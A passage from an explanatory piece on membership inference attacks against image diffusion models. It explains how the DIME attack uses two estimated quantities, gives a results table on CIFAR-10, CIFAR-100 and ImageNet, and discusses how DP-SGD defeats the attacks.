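σ²B² is the squared distance between the tested photo and the weighted average of the nearby training photos, where σ is the amount of noise. V measures how widely those training photos are spread. For an isolated member, the average is the photo itself and both parts are close to zero. A non-member in a dense group of similar photos may happen to lie near their average, but the photos around it are still spread out, so V is large. Earlier attacks used only quantities related to B, and would mistake such a photo for a member.

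The attacker estimates both parts by querying the target with the photo and slightly altered copies of it. The size of the predicted noise gives B, and the way the prediction changes from copy to copy gives V. The attacker then compares a weighted sum of the two estimates with a threshold. This is still a threshold-based attack, although the weight is learned from labelled examples.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Do and Alabi measured the results in the first four rows. They did not test SecMI's neural network, so the last row repeats its 2023 results. SimA uses the average size of the predicted noise over ten noisy copies.

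| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10, found at 1% FPR | CIFAR-100 AUC | CIFAR-100, found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss threshold | 1 | 0.844 | 6.6% | 0.825 | 9.4% |
| SecMI with a threshold | About 12 | 0.885 | 10.5% | 0.881 | 13.3% |
| SimA | 10 | 0.913 | 17.0% | 0.906 | 19.0% |
| DIME | 11 | 0.934 | 47.2% | 0.918 | 26.9% |
| SecMI with a neural network | 12 | 0.951 | 38.0% | 0.940 | 30.2% |

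The last row is reasonably comparable with the others because Do and Alabi reused the public models and data splits from Duan and colleagues for these two datasets. DIME found more members than the neural network on CIFAR-10 and slightly fewer on CIFAR-100, but the network had a higher AUC on both. A better formula has removed much of the classifier's advantage, though nobody has yet shown how well a classifier would do with DIME's two measurements for every pixel.

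DIME also works with very few queries. With two, it found 30.9% of CIFAR-10 members, nearly twice as many as SimA found with 30 queries. But it still needs labels to choose its settings. Do and Alabi used half of the labelled photos for this and tested DIME on the other half, so an outsider who knows no members would probably do worse.

On a larger model trained on ImageNet, DIME found 15.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, and SecMI's threshold version found 0.9%. The non-members came from ImageNetV2, a separately collected set of similar photos, so differences between the collections may have helped DIME.

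All the attacks failed against models trained with DP-SGD, where their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.53. Do and Alabi give the guarantee behind this defence as

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a very small number, here 0.00001. At an FPR of 1%, no attack can find more than about 2.7% of members if ε is 1. The limit rises to about 55% if ε is 4, and at 10 it excludes nothing. The attacks nevertheless did no better than guessing at all three settings, so at the weaker two the protection went well beyond what the formula promises. Such protection can make a diffusion model useless, however. When Duan and colleagues applied DP-SGD to theirs, training failed to converge.
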